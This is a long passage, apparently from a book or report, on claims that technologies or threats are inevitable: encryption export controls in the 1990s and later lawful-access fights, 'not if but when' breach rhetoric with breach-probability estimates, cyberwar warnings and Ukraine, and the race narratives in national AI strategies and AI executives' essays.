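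Freeh rejected the argument that the genie was out of the bottle and that attempts to influence encryption were futile. He conceded that key recovery would not stop every criminal from using something else, but he hoped that products with key recovery would become the ordinary ones, so that most people, including most criminals, would use them without much thought. The number of court-authorized FBI interceptions frustrated by encryption rose from 5 in 1995 to 12 in 1996, but it was still small, and either side could cite it in support of its case.

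### Counting products

The main evidence that containment had already failed was a survey that Walker's company, Trusted Information Systems, began in 1993. In his testimony that October, he reported 264 encryption products from outside the United States. His staff had confirmed 200 of them, 123 of which used DES, and were still checking the other 64. The count reached 656 products from 29 countries by December 1997. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) updated the survey to 805 products from 35 countries. At least 167 of these products used longer keys than DES. Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition that lobbied against the controls, paid part of the cost of the update.

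The numbers are good evidence that people outside the United States could get encryption, but much weaker evidence of its quality. Walker told Congress that the foreign products his company had bought were first-rate, but the National Research Council committee noted that by 1996 the surveyors had brochures for more than 800 products and had obtained fewer than 10 percent of the products themselves. The committee found serious mistakes in some of the foreign brochures and manuals it read. One British product accepted a key of a single character, and an Israeli one let the user set the minimum key length at zero. Publishing a method evidently did not teach everyone to use it well, a small version of the tacit knowledge problem that MacKenzie and Spinardi found in bomb design. American products were not clearly better. An amateur reviewer of eight popular American programs had opened "protected"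 files from four of them in less than two hours.

A count of products also doesn't show how many people use them. William Crowell, the NSA's deputy director, pressed this point. AP (1996) reported that he told a Senate hearing in July 1996 that the genie "is not out of the bottle". The following March, in *Prepared Statement of William P. Crowell*, Crowell (1997) explained that tens of millions of copies of commercial software included encryption but few people were using it. He thought that hundreds of millions would use it with confidence only when there was a trustworthy system for issuing keys and confirming whose they were, and he wanted that system to include key recovery.

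Intelligence agencies relied on picking out interesting messages from large volumes of ordinary unencrypted traffic, so they mainly feared that encryption would become routine. They worried less about a hostile government obtaining good encryption, since the major powers already made their own. A free program that a few enthusiasts downloaded did little harm to their work, but a word processor or browser that encrypted everything automatically would do a great deal. American companies sold most of the software that could do so.

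The industry's complaints about lost sales were some of the best evidence that the export controls worked. Netscape's president estimated that his company would lose $40 million in export sales of encryption products in 1996. If foreign customers had bought equally strong products elsewhere, the controls would have hurt Netscape without slowing encryption. But a Commerce Department and NSA study published that January found no general-purpose software with encryption from any non-American maker. Many of the customers whom American companies lost therefore probably went without encryption or accepted weak encryption. The National Research Council committee concluded that the controls had slowed the use of encryption abroad by more than a trivial amount. It could not say by how much, because Americans, who were free to use any encryption, were not using much either.

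### What the 1996 committee thought was inevitable

Congress had asked for the study, and thirteen of the committee's sixteen members had clearance to see secret material. The committee wrote that "widespread nongovernment use of cryptography", at home and overseas, "is inevitable in the long run". It reasoned that knowledge crosses borders easily and that every country would come to need secure information. It thought export controls could slow the spread of products but not contain the spread of knowledge.

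This is a spread claim, and the committee explicitly refused to turn it into a futility claim. Because encryption would become widely available, its members reasoned, the government should try to manage how that happened. They wrote that national policy could have an important effect on "the rate and nature of the transition". Their recommendations followed from this:

- Making, selling and using encryption of every kind should stay legal inside the United States.
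- The government should relax export controls step by step but not abolish them. Companies should be able to export 56-bit DES easily, and to sell stronger products to approved foreign firms that agreed to hand over readable data on a lawful request.
- The government should try out key escrow for its own communications and stop promoting it aggressively, since nobody yet knew how it would work on a large scale.
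- Congress should consider penalties for using encryption with intent to commit a federal crime, and the government should help police and intelligence agencies to adjust.

Keeping some controls, the committee wrote, would "buy time" for the agencies.

The committee was less accurate about timing. It judged that DES would probably be good enough for most purposes for another decade, because only highly motivated and well-funded organizations could search all its keys. Crowell gave Congress a similar impression in 1997. He estimated that the 250 workstations that had recently broken a 40-bit key would take an average of 41 years to break a 56-bit one. In July 1998 the EFF broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a purpose-built machine that cost less than $250,000.

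### Why the controls fell

The administration relaxed the export controls in stages. At the end of 1996 it moved commercial encryption off the munitions list and let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop key recovery. In July 1999 Barbara McNamara, Crowell's successor at the NSA, still opposed a bill that would have lifted most of the controls (McNamara 1999, *Statement for the Record*). On September 16 the White House announced that it would allow most exports of strong encryption, and the new rules took effect on January 14, 2000.

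Foreign competition was one of several pressures that had built up by then, as companies abroad began to fill the gap they had left open in 1996. Hoffman and colleagues recount the rise of Brokat, a German company that a presidential advisory panel described in 1998. Brokat had barely existed four years earlier, but it had won half of the European market for internet banking software by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in American browsers. Other foreign companies advertised that American products came with red tape and weak keys. Each sale by a foreign company weakened the argument for delay, because the customer got strong encryption anyway and an American company lost the business.

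The courts were another threat. In May 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, holding that the licensing rules for source code violated the First Amendment. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but only after the White House had changed its policy. In Congress, more than half the House had co-sponsored the bill that McNamara opposed, and the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* records that a Senate committee had approved a milder one. Neither bill became law.

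Commerce was probably the most important reason the government relaxed its encryption controls, because it also drove the bills in Congress and had made encryption necessary for millions of people who wanted to shop and bank online. Clipper's technical flaw mattered less, since it discredited only one scheme in 1994 and the administration went on promoting key recovery for years. The claim that encryption was inevitable gave industry a good slogan, but it does not explain the timing. Officials had accepted by 1996 that encryption would spread in the long run, yet they defended the controls for three more years, until commercial and political pressure made the controls too hard to keep.

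The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) describes a policy that still required a government review of products before sale, reports after export, and licenses for some sales to foreign governments. The government had largely stopped trying to delay the spread of encryption but kept much of its ability to see what companies were selling. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the NSA was by then spending about $250 million a year on a program that included influencing the design of commercial products.

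### What the controls left behind

Strong encryption did spread, but later than May expected. Sixteen years after the controls fell, in 2016, WhatsApp finished encrypting the messages of its billion users, and late that year the encrypted share of web pages loaded in the Firefox browser reached about half for the first time. Crowell had been right that ordinary users were waiting for a convenient way to issue and check keys. A free service that did this for websites opened at the end of 2015, without key recovery.

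May's political forecast was much less accurate. Criminals have used encryption for online drug markets and extortion, roughly as he predicted, but governments still collect taxes.

Encryption has not spread equally everywhere, either. In China, the government has blocked WhatsApp since 2017, and most people use WeChat, whose operator can read their messages. The claim about widespread use therefore largely fails there, although a determined user can still obtain strong encryption, as the claim about availability predicted. The government could do this because it controls the country's networks and app stores, and it accepted harm to privacy and commerce that American politicians had not been willing to impose.

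The controls also left a flaw that lasted long after they ended. To sell one product everywhere, American companies had built browsers and web servers that could drop to weak "export-grade" settings, with 40-bit keys for messages and 512-bit keys for the public-key step that sets up a connection. Public-key methods need much longer keys than message encryption does for the same strength. Programmers rarely removed the old settings, because removing them might break something.

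In March 2015 researchers published an attack called FREAK. An attacker positioned between a browser and a website could trick them into using a 512-bit export key, then break that key in several hours with about $100 of rented computing. The researchers demonstrated it on the NSA's public website. Two months later another team described Logjam, a related attack on a different method of setting up keys, which worked against about 8 percent of popular encrypted websites. Both were demonstrations, and companies soon patched their software. But for years after the export controls ended, people had used browsers that an attacker could force down to 1992-level security.

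The industry was right to predict that encryption would spread, but it was wrong to claim, as it often did, that controls were futile. The controls slowed adoption for some years, gave intelligence agencies something of value, and made ordinary people less safe for longer than anyone had planned.

### Lawful access

The dispute resumed in 2014, when Apple and Google began to encrypt phones by default and the FBI's director, James Comey, warned that police were "going dark". Governments now usually ask for "lawful access", meaning companies should be able to give investigators readable data when a court or minister orders it.

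Opponents of rules that require access for investigators still argue that such rules are futile, because criminals will install software from somewhere else and the rules would mostly expose law-abiding people. Their stronger argument is about security and does not depend on a forecast. In *Keys Under Doormats*, Abelson, Anderson, Bellovin and colleagues (2015) argued that any system built to let investigators in also gives attackers a new way in. In 2024 investigators found that Chinese hackers had broken into American phone companies, reportedly reaching the systems that carry out court-ordered wiretaps. That December US officials advised people to use encrypted messaging.

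Officials also argue from the spread of encryption, saying that it is becoming the default everywhere and that police will lose access unless legislators act now. Their evidence has sometimes been as unreliable as the product counts of the 1990s. For months the FBI told Congress and the public that encryption had locked it out of nearly 7,800 phones in a single year. In 2018 it admitted that it had counted many of them more than once. The true figure was probably between 1,000 and 2,000.

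In June 2025 the European Commission promised to produce a technology roadmap on encryption in 2026 and look for ways to give police access without weakening security. Britain had already secretly ordered Apple in January 2025 to provide access to encrypted cloud backups, according to the *Washington Post*, and in February Apple stopped offering its strongest backup encryption to new British users. The US director of national intelligence announced in August that Britain had agreed to drop the demand, but the *Financial Times* reported in October that Britain had issued a new order covering only British users. Anyone in Britain could still encrypt files with free software before storing them, as PGP users could in 1991, but most people use their phone's default settings.

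## Breaches and cyberwar: "not if but when", 2002 to 2022

In the 1990s, software companies claimed that encryption would spread whatever governments did. Over the next two decades, security officials and vendors similarly claimed that attackers would get into every organization's computers, and that the only question was when. Some officials also warned that a hostile state or terrorist group would use computers to cause a national disaster. Speakers often raised both dangers together, but there is much better evidence that most organizations will suffer some kind of breach than that a catastrophic cyberwar is coming.

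Breaches already looked almost universal in April 2002, when the Computer Security Institute, a membership body for security staff, published its annual survey with the FBI. About 90 percent of the organizations that replied had detected a breach in the past year. But the survey counted computer viruses (detected by 85 percent) and employees' misuse of the internet at work (78 percent) as breaches, so an organization could be included in the 90 percent because one employee had downloaded pirated software.

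### Two types of company

Debora Plunkett, who led the NSA directorate that protects sensitive government networks, presented the inevitability of breaches as a rule for engineers. In December 2010, soon after WikiLeaks began publishing American diplomatic cables, she told a conference that "There's no such thing as 'secure' any more", as Fox News reported. She said her agency had to build its systems on the assumption that adversaries would get in. In a longer quotation on the website of the research firm Securosis, she added that designers should assume that every component is unsafe. This assumption doesn't have to be true of every network to be useful. Rash (2010) pointed out in *Taking Heed to NSA's Assumption on Security Breaches Is Sound First Step* that good security design already allowed for breaches.

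Vendors stated the assumption as fact. In August 2011 Dmitri Alperovitch of the security company McAfee divided the world's 2,000 largest firms into "those that know they've been compromised and those that don't yet know." His evidence was the logs of one server used by a group of hackers, from which McAfee identified about 70 victims. The logs showed a serious spying campaign, but not that all 2,000 firms had been compromised. The claim was also impossible to refute, because any firm that found no intruder fell into the second group.

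The best-known version came from Robert Mueller, the FBI's director, in a March 2012 speech to the security industry. "There are only two types of companies," he said. "Those that have been hacked, and those that will be." Associated Press (2012) noted that the growing interest in cyber-defense could mean good business for many of his listeners. Mueller also wanted companies to report attacks, which they often kept quiet to avoid bad publicity. He promised that the FBI would respect their privacy if they came forward, and a firm may find it easier to admit to a breach if every firm has one.

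### Designing for an intruder

Companies traditionally relied on firewalls to keep outsiders out of their networks, but anyone who got past the firewall, for example with a stolen password, met few obstacles inside. In 2013 thieves stole a refrigeration contractor's login to the American retailer Target, worked their way to its payment systems and took the details of about 40 million cards.

From 2010 John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, promoted an alternative called zero trust, in which users and devices are not trusted just because they are inside the network. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for the US government, described the design in SP 800-207, published in August 2020. When an accountant opens the payroll system from an office laptop, for example, a gateway intercepts the request, and a separate program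 checks the accountant's identity, whether the laptop has its security updates, and whether the accountant's job involves payroll. If all three checks pass, the gateway opens a connection to payroll only, and the checks continue while the connection lasts. A thief with the accountant's password would still need an approved laptop, and getting into payroll would not give the thief access to the engineering files.

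This became federal policy after Russian spies got into several US agencies through a tampered update to SolarWinds software. Investigators discovered the intrusion in December 2020, and President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 the following May. Under the order's definition, the zero trust model "assumes that a breach is inevitable or has likely already occurred", a line the security vendor Illumio quoted with approval in *Operationalizing the Biden Administration's Cybersecurity Executive Order with Zero Trust*. In January 2022 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies, published its *Federal Zero Trust Strategy* (M-22-09). It gave civilian agencies until the end of September 2024 to meet requirements such as encrypting internal traffic. Eric Mill, an OMB adviser, said agencies had to expect that some breach was "potentially inevitable", according to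 GovCIO Media & Research's *Government Moves to Implement Comprehensive Zero Trust Security*. Read literally, this means only that a breach might be unavoidable, which is easier to defend than Mueller's version.

The inevitability claim is written into the order, so it clearly counted as a reason. It probably wasn't the deciding one, since the SolarWinds affair would have led to some kind of reform anyway. The claim had more influence on which reform the government chose, because analysts and vendors had spent a decade preparing a remedy that fitted it, zero trust. Forrester took "a bit of a victory lap" in *Biden Executive Order Bets Big On Zero Trust*. President Trump amended Biden's order in June 2025 but kept its zero trust requirements, according to *Executive Order 14028*, a summary by Carahsoft, which resells technology to the government.

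Firm figures on how far private spending moved are scarce. In its 2013 forecast "Prevention Is Futile in 2020", the research firm Gartner expected rapid detection and response to take up 60 percent of corporate security budgets by 2020, up from less than 10 percent. Vendors built a large business in tools that watch for intruders. But after Biden's order, an executive at Illumio still complained that people spent "all this money trying to prevent a breach" and never discussed what came next. Both Gartner and Illumio had a commercial interest in the subject, and neither measured the shift in spending.

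Gartner's title called prevention futile, but the federal strategy contradicts that. One of OMB's main requirements was a preventive measure, a login method that resists phishing (fake messages that trick people into handing over passwords).

### How long is "when"?

If an organization has the same chance p of a breach every year, and one year's luck doesn't affect the next, its chance of at least one breach in n years is

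1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a company has a 5 percent chance of a breach each year, its chance of at least one breach over 20 years is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. That chance passes one half in the fourteenth year and reaches 95 percent only after about 58 years. "Not if but when" is true of any constant risk over a long enough period, but few companies plan 58 years ahead, and many don't last that long.

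The yearly chance of a breach depends heavily on what counts as one. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology runs an annual survey with the Home Office. In the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), 43 percent of businesses had noticed a breach or attack in the past year, but about half of these had seen only phishing. About 19 percent had been the victim of a cyber crime, 3 percent of one other than phishing, and 1 percent of ransomware, in which criminals lock up a victim's files and demand payment.

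Researchers have also estimated the risk from public records. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), sponsored by a US government agency, put a typical firm's yearly chance of a significant incident at 2.5 percent in 2008 and 9.3 percent in 2024. These are upper estimates because the study divided by the number of organizations in its incident database, which excludes those with no recorded incident. However, it could count only incidents that became public, which lowers the estimates. The table applies the formula to each figure.

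| What counts as a breach | One year | Five years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any breach or attack (DSIT) | 43% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| Any cyber crime (DSIT) | 19% | 65% | 99% |
| A publicly recorded incident (Cyentia Institute) | 9.3% | 39% | 86% |
| The 5 percent example | 5% | 23% | 64% |
| A cyber crime other than phishing (DSIT) | 3% | 14% | 46% |
| Ransomware (DSIT) | 1% | 5% | 18% |

A speaker can therefore support "every company" with the top row and then describe the consequences of the bottom one.

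Even these figures are probably too high for the longer periods, because the formula treats all firms alike. If a tenth of firms faced a 50 percent chance every year and the rest faced none, the average would still be 5 percent, but after 20 years only a tenth of firms would have had a breach, instead of 64 percent. Real firms differ less than that, but DSIT found that victims of cyber crime suffered a median of 3 crimes in the year and a mean of 19, so a minority of firms took most of the attacks. Cyentia Institute put the yearly chance at 11.2 percent for manufacturers and 4.5 percent for utilities.

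The formula also shows how much prevention helps. If better passwords and faster updates cut a firm's yearly chance of a breach from 5 percent to 2.5 percent, its chance of a breach within 20 years falls from 64 percent to 40 percent. The firm may still be breached "eventually", but it can expect half as many breaches.

### Were breaches getting worse?

Many vendors' reports in the early 2010s described breaches as growing rapidly. Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, tested this with a public list of American data breaches that the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a nonprofit group, had compiled since 2005. They used the 2,253 breaches for which the list gave a number of exposed records. They separated malicious breaches, such as hacking, from negligent ones, such as a lost laptop, and compared statistical models in which the size and daily number of breaches changed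 over time with models in which they did not. In every case, a model without change best balanced accuracy against complexity. The median malicious breach exposed about 3,100 records and the median negligent one fewer than 400, and both figures stayed steady over the ten years.

The apparent growth came largely from a few enormous breaches, which can make one year's total several times the previous year's. The security company Symantec reported that the number of exposed records rose 493 percent from 2012 to 2013, but that figure included a breach first reported at 200 million records and later at 3.1 million. Correcting it brought the rise down to 282 percent. When Edwards and colleagues simulated ten-year histories from their model, which had no trend, a rise that large still appeared in 17.6 percent of year-to-year comparisons.

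The forecasts by Edwards and colleagues did less well. They gave a 16.2 percent chance of a malicious breach of 130 million records or more in the three years from September 2015. Within two years, Yahoo had disclosed breaches of 500 million and at least a billion accounts, and the credit bureau Equifax had disclosed one that affected about 147 million people. Edwards and colleagues had noticed that their curve fitted the largest breaches poorly, and they warned that their data might not yet show a recent jump. Their finding of no growth is convincing for ordinary breaches up to 2015, but much less so for the largest ones.

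In newer data from the Cyentia Institute, public incidents rose from about 450 a quarter in 2008 to about 3,000 in 2024, with a plateau in the mid-2010s and a fresh rise from around 2019 that Cyentia attributes mainly to ransomware. Some of the early rise came from new laws that made companies disclose breaches. But in the British survey, which doesn't depend on disclosure, the share of businesses reporting a breach or attack fell from 50 percent in 2023/2024 to 43 percent a year later and then stayed there.

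Estimates of the money lost were much less reliable than the counts. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, explained why with the example of a survey of 1,000 people in a country of 200 million. Each respondent stands for 200,000 people, so one person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to the national total. Mistakes don't cancel out, because nobody can report a loss below zero, while an exaggeration has no upper limit. Since few people are victims, a small share of respondents who make things up can outweigh the real answers. The Federal Trade Commission threw out two implausible answers from its 2006 survey of nearly 5,000 people. Keeping them would have added $37.3 billion and roughly tripled the estimate.

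In 2009 an AT&T executive told a Senate committee that cybercrime brought in about $1 trillion a year, while a Cisco researcher put that year's losses at $560 million. Florêncio and Herley concluded in *Sex, Lies & Cybercrime Surveys* that nobody should put any faith in such surveys. Adam Shostack, whose own book had criticized security surveys, agreed with much of the paper but looked for "a small exception". The British survey now follows some of Florêncio and Herley's advice by publishing medians. The median cost of a business's most disruptive breach was £0. One in twenty put the cost at £4,000 or more, and DSIT admits that a survey of this size can't measure rare disasters properly.

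### Preparation and excuses

Expecting a breach should lead an organization to keep backups, rehearse its response and limit what one stolen password can open. Most large organizations have done some of this. DSIT found that 76 percent of large British businesses had a formal plan for responding to an incident. Only 25 percent of all businesses had one, although 72 percent said cyber security was a high priority for senior management. Many firms had evidently heard that a breach was coming but did little about it.

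The claim that everyone gets hacked can also become an excuse, because it makes a careless company look merely unlucky. Equifax's managers, for example, failed both to keep hackers out and to detect them quickly. In March 2017 a fix came out for a flaw in software that the company used. Its staff didn't apply the fix to a system that handled customer complaints, and hackers came in through that system in May. They stayed for 76 days, partly because an expired certificate had left a monitoring device unable to inspect encrypted traffic. A House committee later called the breach "entirely preventable". Equifax was very likely to be breached at some point, but this breach depended on a particular set of mistakes.

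The ransomware attack that shut Colonial Pipeline, a major American fuel supplier, in May 2021 was simpler still. The criminals used a leaked password to get into an old remote-access account that wasn't protected by two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity. In late 2025 only 47 percent of British businesses used two-factor authentication. That share can change, since among the smallest firms it had risen from 35 to 43 percent in a year.

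"Assume breach" probably did more good than harm as an engineering design rule, because the resulting designs keep intruders out as well as contain them. As a slogan, it did more harm than good. Both judgments rest on individual cases, since no study has compared similar firms that did and didn't believe it.

### A cyber Pearl Harbor

The security consultant Winn Schwartau warned Congress of an "electronic Pearl Harbor" in 1991. In July 2002 Gartner and the US Naval War College ran an exercise to see what a "digital Pearl Harbor" would require. The participants concluded that attackers would need about $200 million, the intelligence resources of a state and five years of preparation. The exercise suggested that such an attack was possible but that few could mount one.

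The warning carried the most weight when Leon Panetta, the US secretary of defense, gave it. In New York on October 11, 2012, he said that attackers might derail trains carrying lethal chemicals, contaminate water supplies or shut down much of the power grid. He said several such attacks at once, combined with a physical attack, could be a "cyber Pearl Harbor". Garamone (2012) reported in *Panetta spells out DOD roles in cyberdefense* that Panetta had used the phrase many times before.

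Panetta had real evidence. In *Defending the Nation from Cyber Attack* (2012), the transcript of the speech, he described a virus called Shamoon that had ruined more than 30,000 computers at Saudi Arabia's state oil company two months earlier. He also said intruders had already gained access to the control systems of some American infrastructure. His case became more credible in February 2024, when US agencies announced that Chinese hackers had been inside some American infrastructure networks for at least five years, apparently preparing to disrupt them in a crisis.

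Panetta said that the attack "could" happen, not that it was inevitable, and that Congress could make it less likely by passing a bill to set security standards for power plants, pipelines and water systems. Such a warning, like Merton's suicidal prophecy, succeeds if it proves false. The bill had stalled in the Senate in August 2012 and failed again in November. In February 2013 President Obama issued an executive order that led to voluntary standards instead. The warning therefore helped to produce some policy, though much less than Panetta had asked for.

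Critics thought the comparison was misleading. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Why "Cyber Pearl Harbor" Won't Be Like Pearl Harbor At All* called the speech late and lacking in "both reality and imagination". Thomas Rid, then at King's College London, had already argued against such talk in a 2012 article, "Cyber War Will Not Take Place". Following the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz, he held that an act of war must be violent, must force an opponent to do something, and must have a political purpose. He argued that no known cyberattack met all three conditions. He classed the attacks that people called cyberwar as sabotage, espionage or subversion, and thought that hacking often made these less violent because spies and saboteurs no longer had to go in person.

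Much of Rid's argument is about definitions, although his title sounds like a forecast. John Stone replied in the same journal that an act of war needs force, which can break things without killing anyone. The reply by Gary McGraw, a software security expert, was titled "Cyber War Is Inevitable (Unless We Build Security In)", which calls cyberwar inevitable but also offers a way to prevent it. Rid's observation that no cyberattack had killed anyone has since weakened a little. In 2025 a London hospital trust said that delays caused by a ransomware attack had contributed to a patient's death, but the attackers were criminals after money, so the case doesn't meet Rid's definition of war.

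Brito and Watkins (2012) attacked the evidence behind the warnings. They compared them with the run-up to the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when officials made claims about Iraqi weapons based on intelligence the public couldn't check, newspapers repeated the claims, and the weapons turned out not to exist. They called this threat inflation, which means making a danger seem greater or more urgent than a disinterested analysis would. Legislators, contractors, journalists and officials each had their own motives for doing it. *Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either*, a reply on the blog of Princeton University's CITP, accepted that the topic deserved debate but rejected their conclusions.

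The comparison with Iraq fits the style of persuasion better than the facts. Officials asked people to trust secret evidence, and they mixed nuisances such as overloaded bank websites with imagined mass casualties. But the intrusions and wiped computers were real, unlike Iraq's stockpiles. The public couldn't judge how close those attacks came to a disaster.

### Ukraine

The best evidence has since come from Ukraine. In December 2015 Russian hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers for several hours. In 2017 Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, a destructive program aimed at Ukraine. It spread worldwide and did more than $10 billion of damage, by a White House estimate.

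On February 24, 2022, about an hour before the full-scale invasion began, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems, some of which the Ukrainian military used. The attack also cut remote control of 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. Over the following weeks, Russian hackers wiped data at dozens of Ukrainian organizations. That October, they tripped circuit breakers at a substation on the same day that Russia began mass missile strikes on the power system. The hackers caused one local outage, while President Zelensky said that little more than a week of strikes had destroyed 30 percent of Ukraine's power stations. In December 2023, Russian hackers did much greater harm when they knocked out the country's largest mobile operator, leaving some of its 24 million customers without service for days.

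An attack combining hacking with physical force, like the one Panetta described, took place, and the missiles did nearly all of the damage. This supports Rid's view that hacking mostly assists other kinds of action. It doesn't settle whether the warnings were exaggerated, because Ukraine had prepared. Its engineers had dealt with eight years of attacks, its government moved data to servers abroad, and companies such as Microsoft helped find the intruders. In April 2022 defenders stopped an attack on the grid that, according to a Ukrainian official, could have cut power to two million people.

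## How governments, executives and senators described AI as unavoidable, 2017 to 2024

From 2017, governments described AI as something that was coming whether or not a country was ready, in a tone similar to officials' earlier warnings of a cyber Pearl Harbor. Those officials wanted to prevent an attack, whereas most governments wanted AI to come and hoped to get more of it than their rivals.

### Four governments, one story

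Bareis and Katzenbach (2021), in *Talking AI into Being*, compared 14 AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. They selected any text that a government had officially published as an AI strategy and that contained some policy measures, so the set includes a speech by President Emmanuel Macron and the summary of a White House summit as well as formal plans. They read the documents closely without regard to country, grouped the recurring themes, and worked out how these fitted together. They did no quantitative analysis, so their results depend on their judgment and the passages they quote.

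The governments of China, France, Germany and the United States told nearly the same story about AI. They described it as a revolution, either without precedent or the latest in a line of great ones. They said other countries were pursuing it, so a nation that fell behind would lose wealth and security. Because the consequences were uncertain, they argued, the country needed leaders who would steer. The Chinese government wrote in its 2017 plan that AI "will profoundly change human society and life". Macron said in 2018 that the revolution was not 50 or 60 years off and that "it is happening today". The German government warned in its high-tech strategy that "the fast beat the slow". The US Defense Department wrote that failure to adopt AI would leave the country with "legacy systems irrelevant to the defense of our people".

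Bareis and Katzenbach use the word "inevitable" to describe these statements, but it does not appear in the passages they quote. The passages also make different claims. Macron's claim was about the pace of AI, while the German government and the Defense Department made race arguments, which hold that a slow country will suffer because others are fast. A race argument can be sound even if all the countries together could hold the technology back.

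Finland's AI steering group wrote in 2019 that progress "will inevitably lead to systems that are much more like humans". *Recalibrating assumptions on AI* (Holland Michel, 2023) quotes the line in a footnote. The group was claiming that such systems would be invented, but it gave only a very rough date, saying AI might match human performance in 20 to 50 years.

These accounts describe AI as sweeping over societies like a force of nature, yet they also emphasize political leadership. Bareis and Katzenbach call the turn to leadership "somewhat inconsistent" and think it is useful to politicians, who can present the technology as beyond debate and themselves as indispensable. But both claims can be true. The committee that studied encryption for Congress in 1996 thought that encryption would inevitably spread but that policy could still affect how fast and in what form. A government may believe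 the same about AI.

The countries also wanted different things from the technology. The German government stressed manufacturing and ethics, under the label "AI made in Germany". Macron talked about medicine, transport and the climate, and warned of an "Orwellian syndrome" in which technology becomes a means of control. The Trump administration promised to remove barriers for American industry and workers. The Chinese government wanted systems that would detect changes in the psychology of groups, and expected AI to play an "irreplaceable role" in keeping society stable. These differences are the best evidence in the study against technological determinism, since the four governments were responding to much the same technology and each wanted it to serve its own political aims.

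Bareis and Katzenbach call each of these visions a sociotechnical imaginary, a shared and publicly performed picture of a desirable future that people expect science and technology to bring. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the term in 2009 in a comparison of nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that in an AI strategy, the government also attaches money, rules and institutions to the future it describes. Officials must then deliver the results they promised, much as van Lente and Rip found in Dutch membrane research, and the chosen path becomes hard to leave.

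This "lock-in" is a reasonable prediction, but Bareis and Katzenbach did not test it. They did not track spending after publication, and a government that already planned to fund AI would have written much the same prose to justify the spending. They do show that the narrative can persist when a different party takes power. In 2021 the Biden administration, which had rejected much of its predecessor's program, also described technological leadership as the basis of American prosperity.

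### Talk of a race

All four governments described AI as a contest between nations. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) had already warned that such language was dangerous in itself, apart from the danger of an actual race. The risks they named included developers cutting corners on safety and a higher chance of conflict between states. They looked for ways to describe AI that would encourage countries to work together.

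Race talk can help to start a real race by lowering trust. During the Cold War, for example, John F. Kennedy warned in his 1960 presidential campaign of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor. The Soviet Union turned out to have only a handful of intercontinental missiles, fewer than the United States, yet Kennedy's administration ordered a thousand Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union later built up its own force. The mistaken belief made the American buildup much easier to defend, though it was not the only cause.

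Holland Michel, writing for the British policy institute Chatham House, listed the race among four assumptions that AI policy documents had left largely unchallenged. He argued that a state in a hurry may adopt AI in ways that do not serve its people. He also doubted how far the technology would go, and allowed in April 2023 that language models might manage "a passable high school essay". Models have since gone far beyond that, so the governments he criticized forecast AI's abilities better than he did. His objection to racing does not depend on his doubts about the technology, and if anything it matters more when the systems are powerful.

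### Weapons and empty promises

In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). Its chairman was Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and its vice chairman was Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense. Its members included Andy Jassy of Amazon and Safra Catz of Oracle, whose companies sell computing services to the government.

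In its final report of March 2021, the commission rejected a global ban on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a further human order. Diplomats had been discussing these weapons at the United Nations since 2014. According to The Next Web's *National security commission led by ex-Google CEO urges US to ignore calls* (2021), the commissioners reasoned that any commitments from Russia or China "likely would be empty ones". Information Age's *US urged to ignore AI weapons ban* quotes a longer version from the draft, in which they added that a ban would probably run counter to American strategic interests.

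The commissioners made a race argument, but they also proposed ways to control AI weapons. In the official summary of NSCAI's chapter *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, they wrote that nobody could currently verify an arms control agreement on such weapons, and they asked the Defense and Energy departments to develop ways to do so. They expected makeshift weapons assembled from commercial parts to be especially hard to control, but they wanted sophisticated ones to have built-in features that stop unauthorized people from using or reprogramming them.

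The commissioners also made an exception that is hard to reconcile with their reason for rejecting a ban. They recommended that the United States declare that only humans may authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and that it press Russia and China to do the same. They admitted that such promises could not be verified but thought they could still help, because a country that trusts its rivals not to automate their nuclear launches has less reason to automate its own. They called this a "classic prisoner's dilemma", but it is closer to the trust game.

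The commissioners therefore thought an unverifiable promise from Russia or China was worth seeking on nuclear launch decisions but not on autonomous weapons. This was most likely because they saw no advantage in a machine that could launch nuclear missiles, but expected autonomous weapons to bring "substantial military and even humanitarian benefit". They might well have opposed the ban on autonomous weapons even if they had trusted Russia and China. The Biden administration adopted the recommended nuclear policy in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. There was still no treaty on autonomous weapons.

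### What the chief executives left out

In the fall of 2024, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published *The Intelligence Age*. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, followed with *Machines of Loving Grace*. Both essays were mainly about the good that AI could do.

In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) found four techniques in both essays. Each author presents himself as a sober observer, then makes enormous predictions. He places AI at the end of a long historical progression. He admits risks only as a step toward arguing that the benefits will prevail. He describes a future that nobody could reach without companies like his, but he hardly mentions his own company and never mentions its revenue or competitors.

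The historical progression bears most directly on inevitability, and much of its effect comes from grammar. Altman writes that "Technology brought us from the Stone Age to the Agricultural Age", which makes technology the agent. He writes that the path to the next age "is paved with compute, energy, and human will". The passive verb leaves out who does the paving, and people appear only as "human will", one of the materials. Altman sums up the success of deep learning, the method of training large neural networks on a great deal of data, as "deep learning worked". Barkett correctly observes that no person appears in this sentence, though he calls it passive when it is active.

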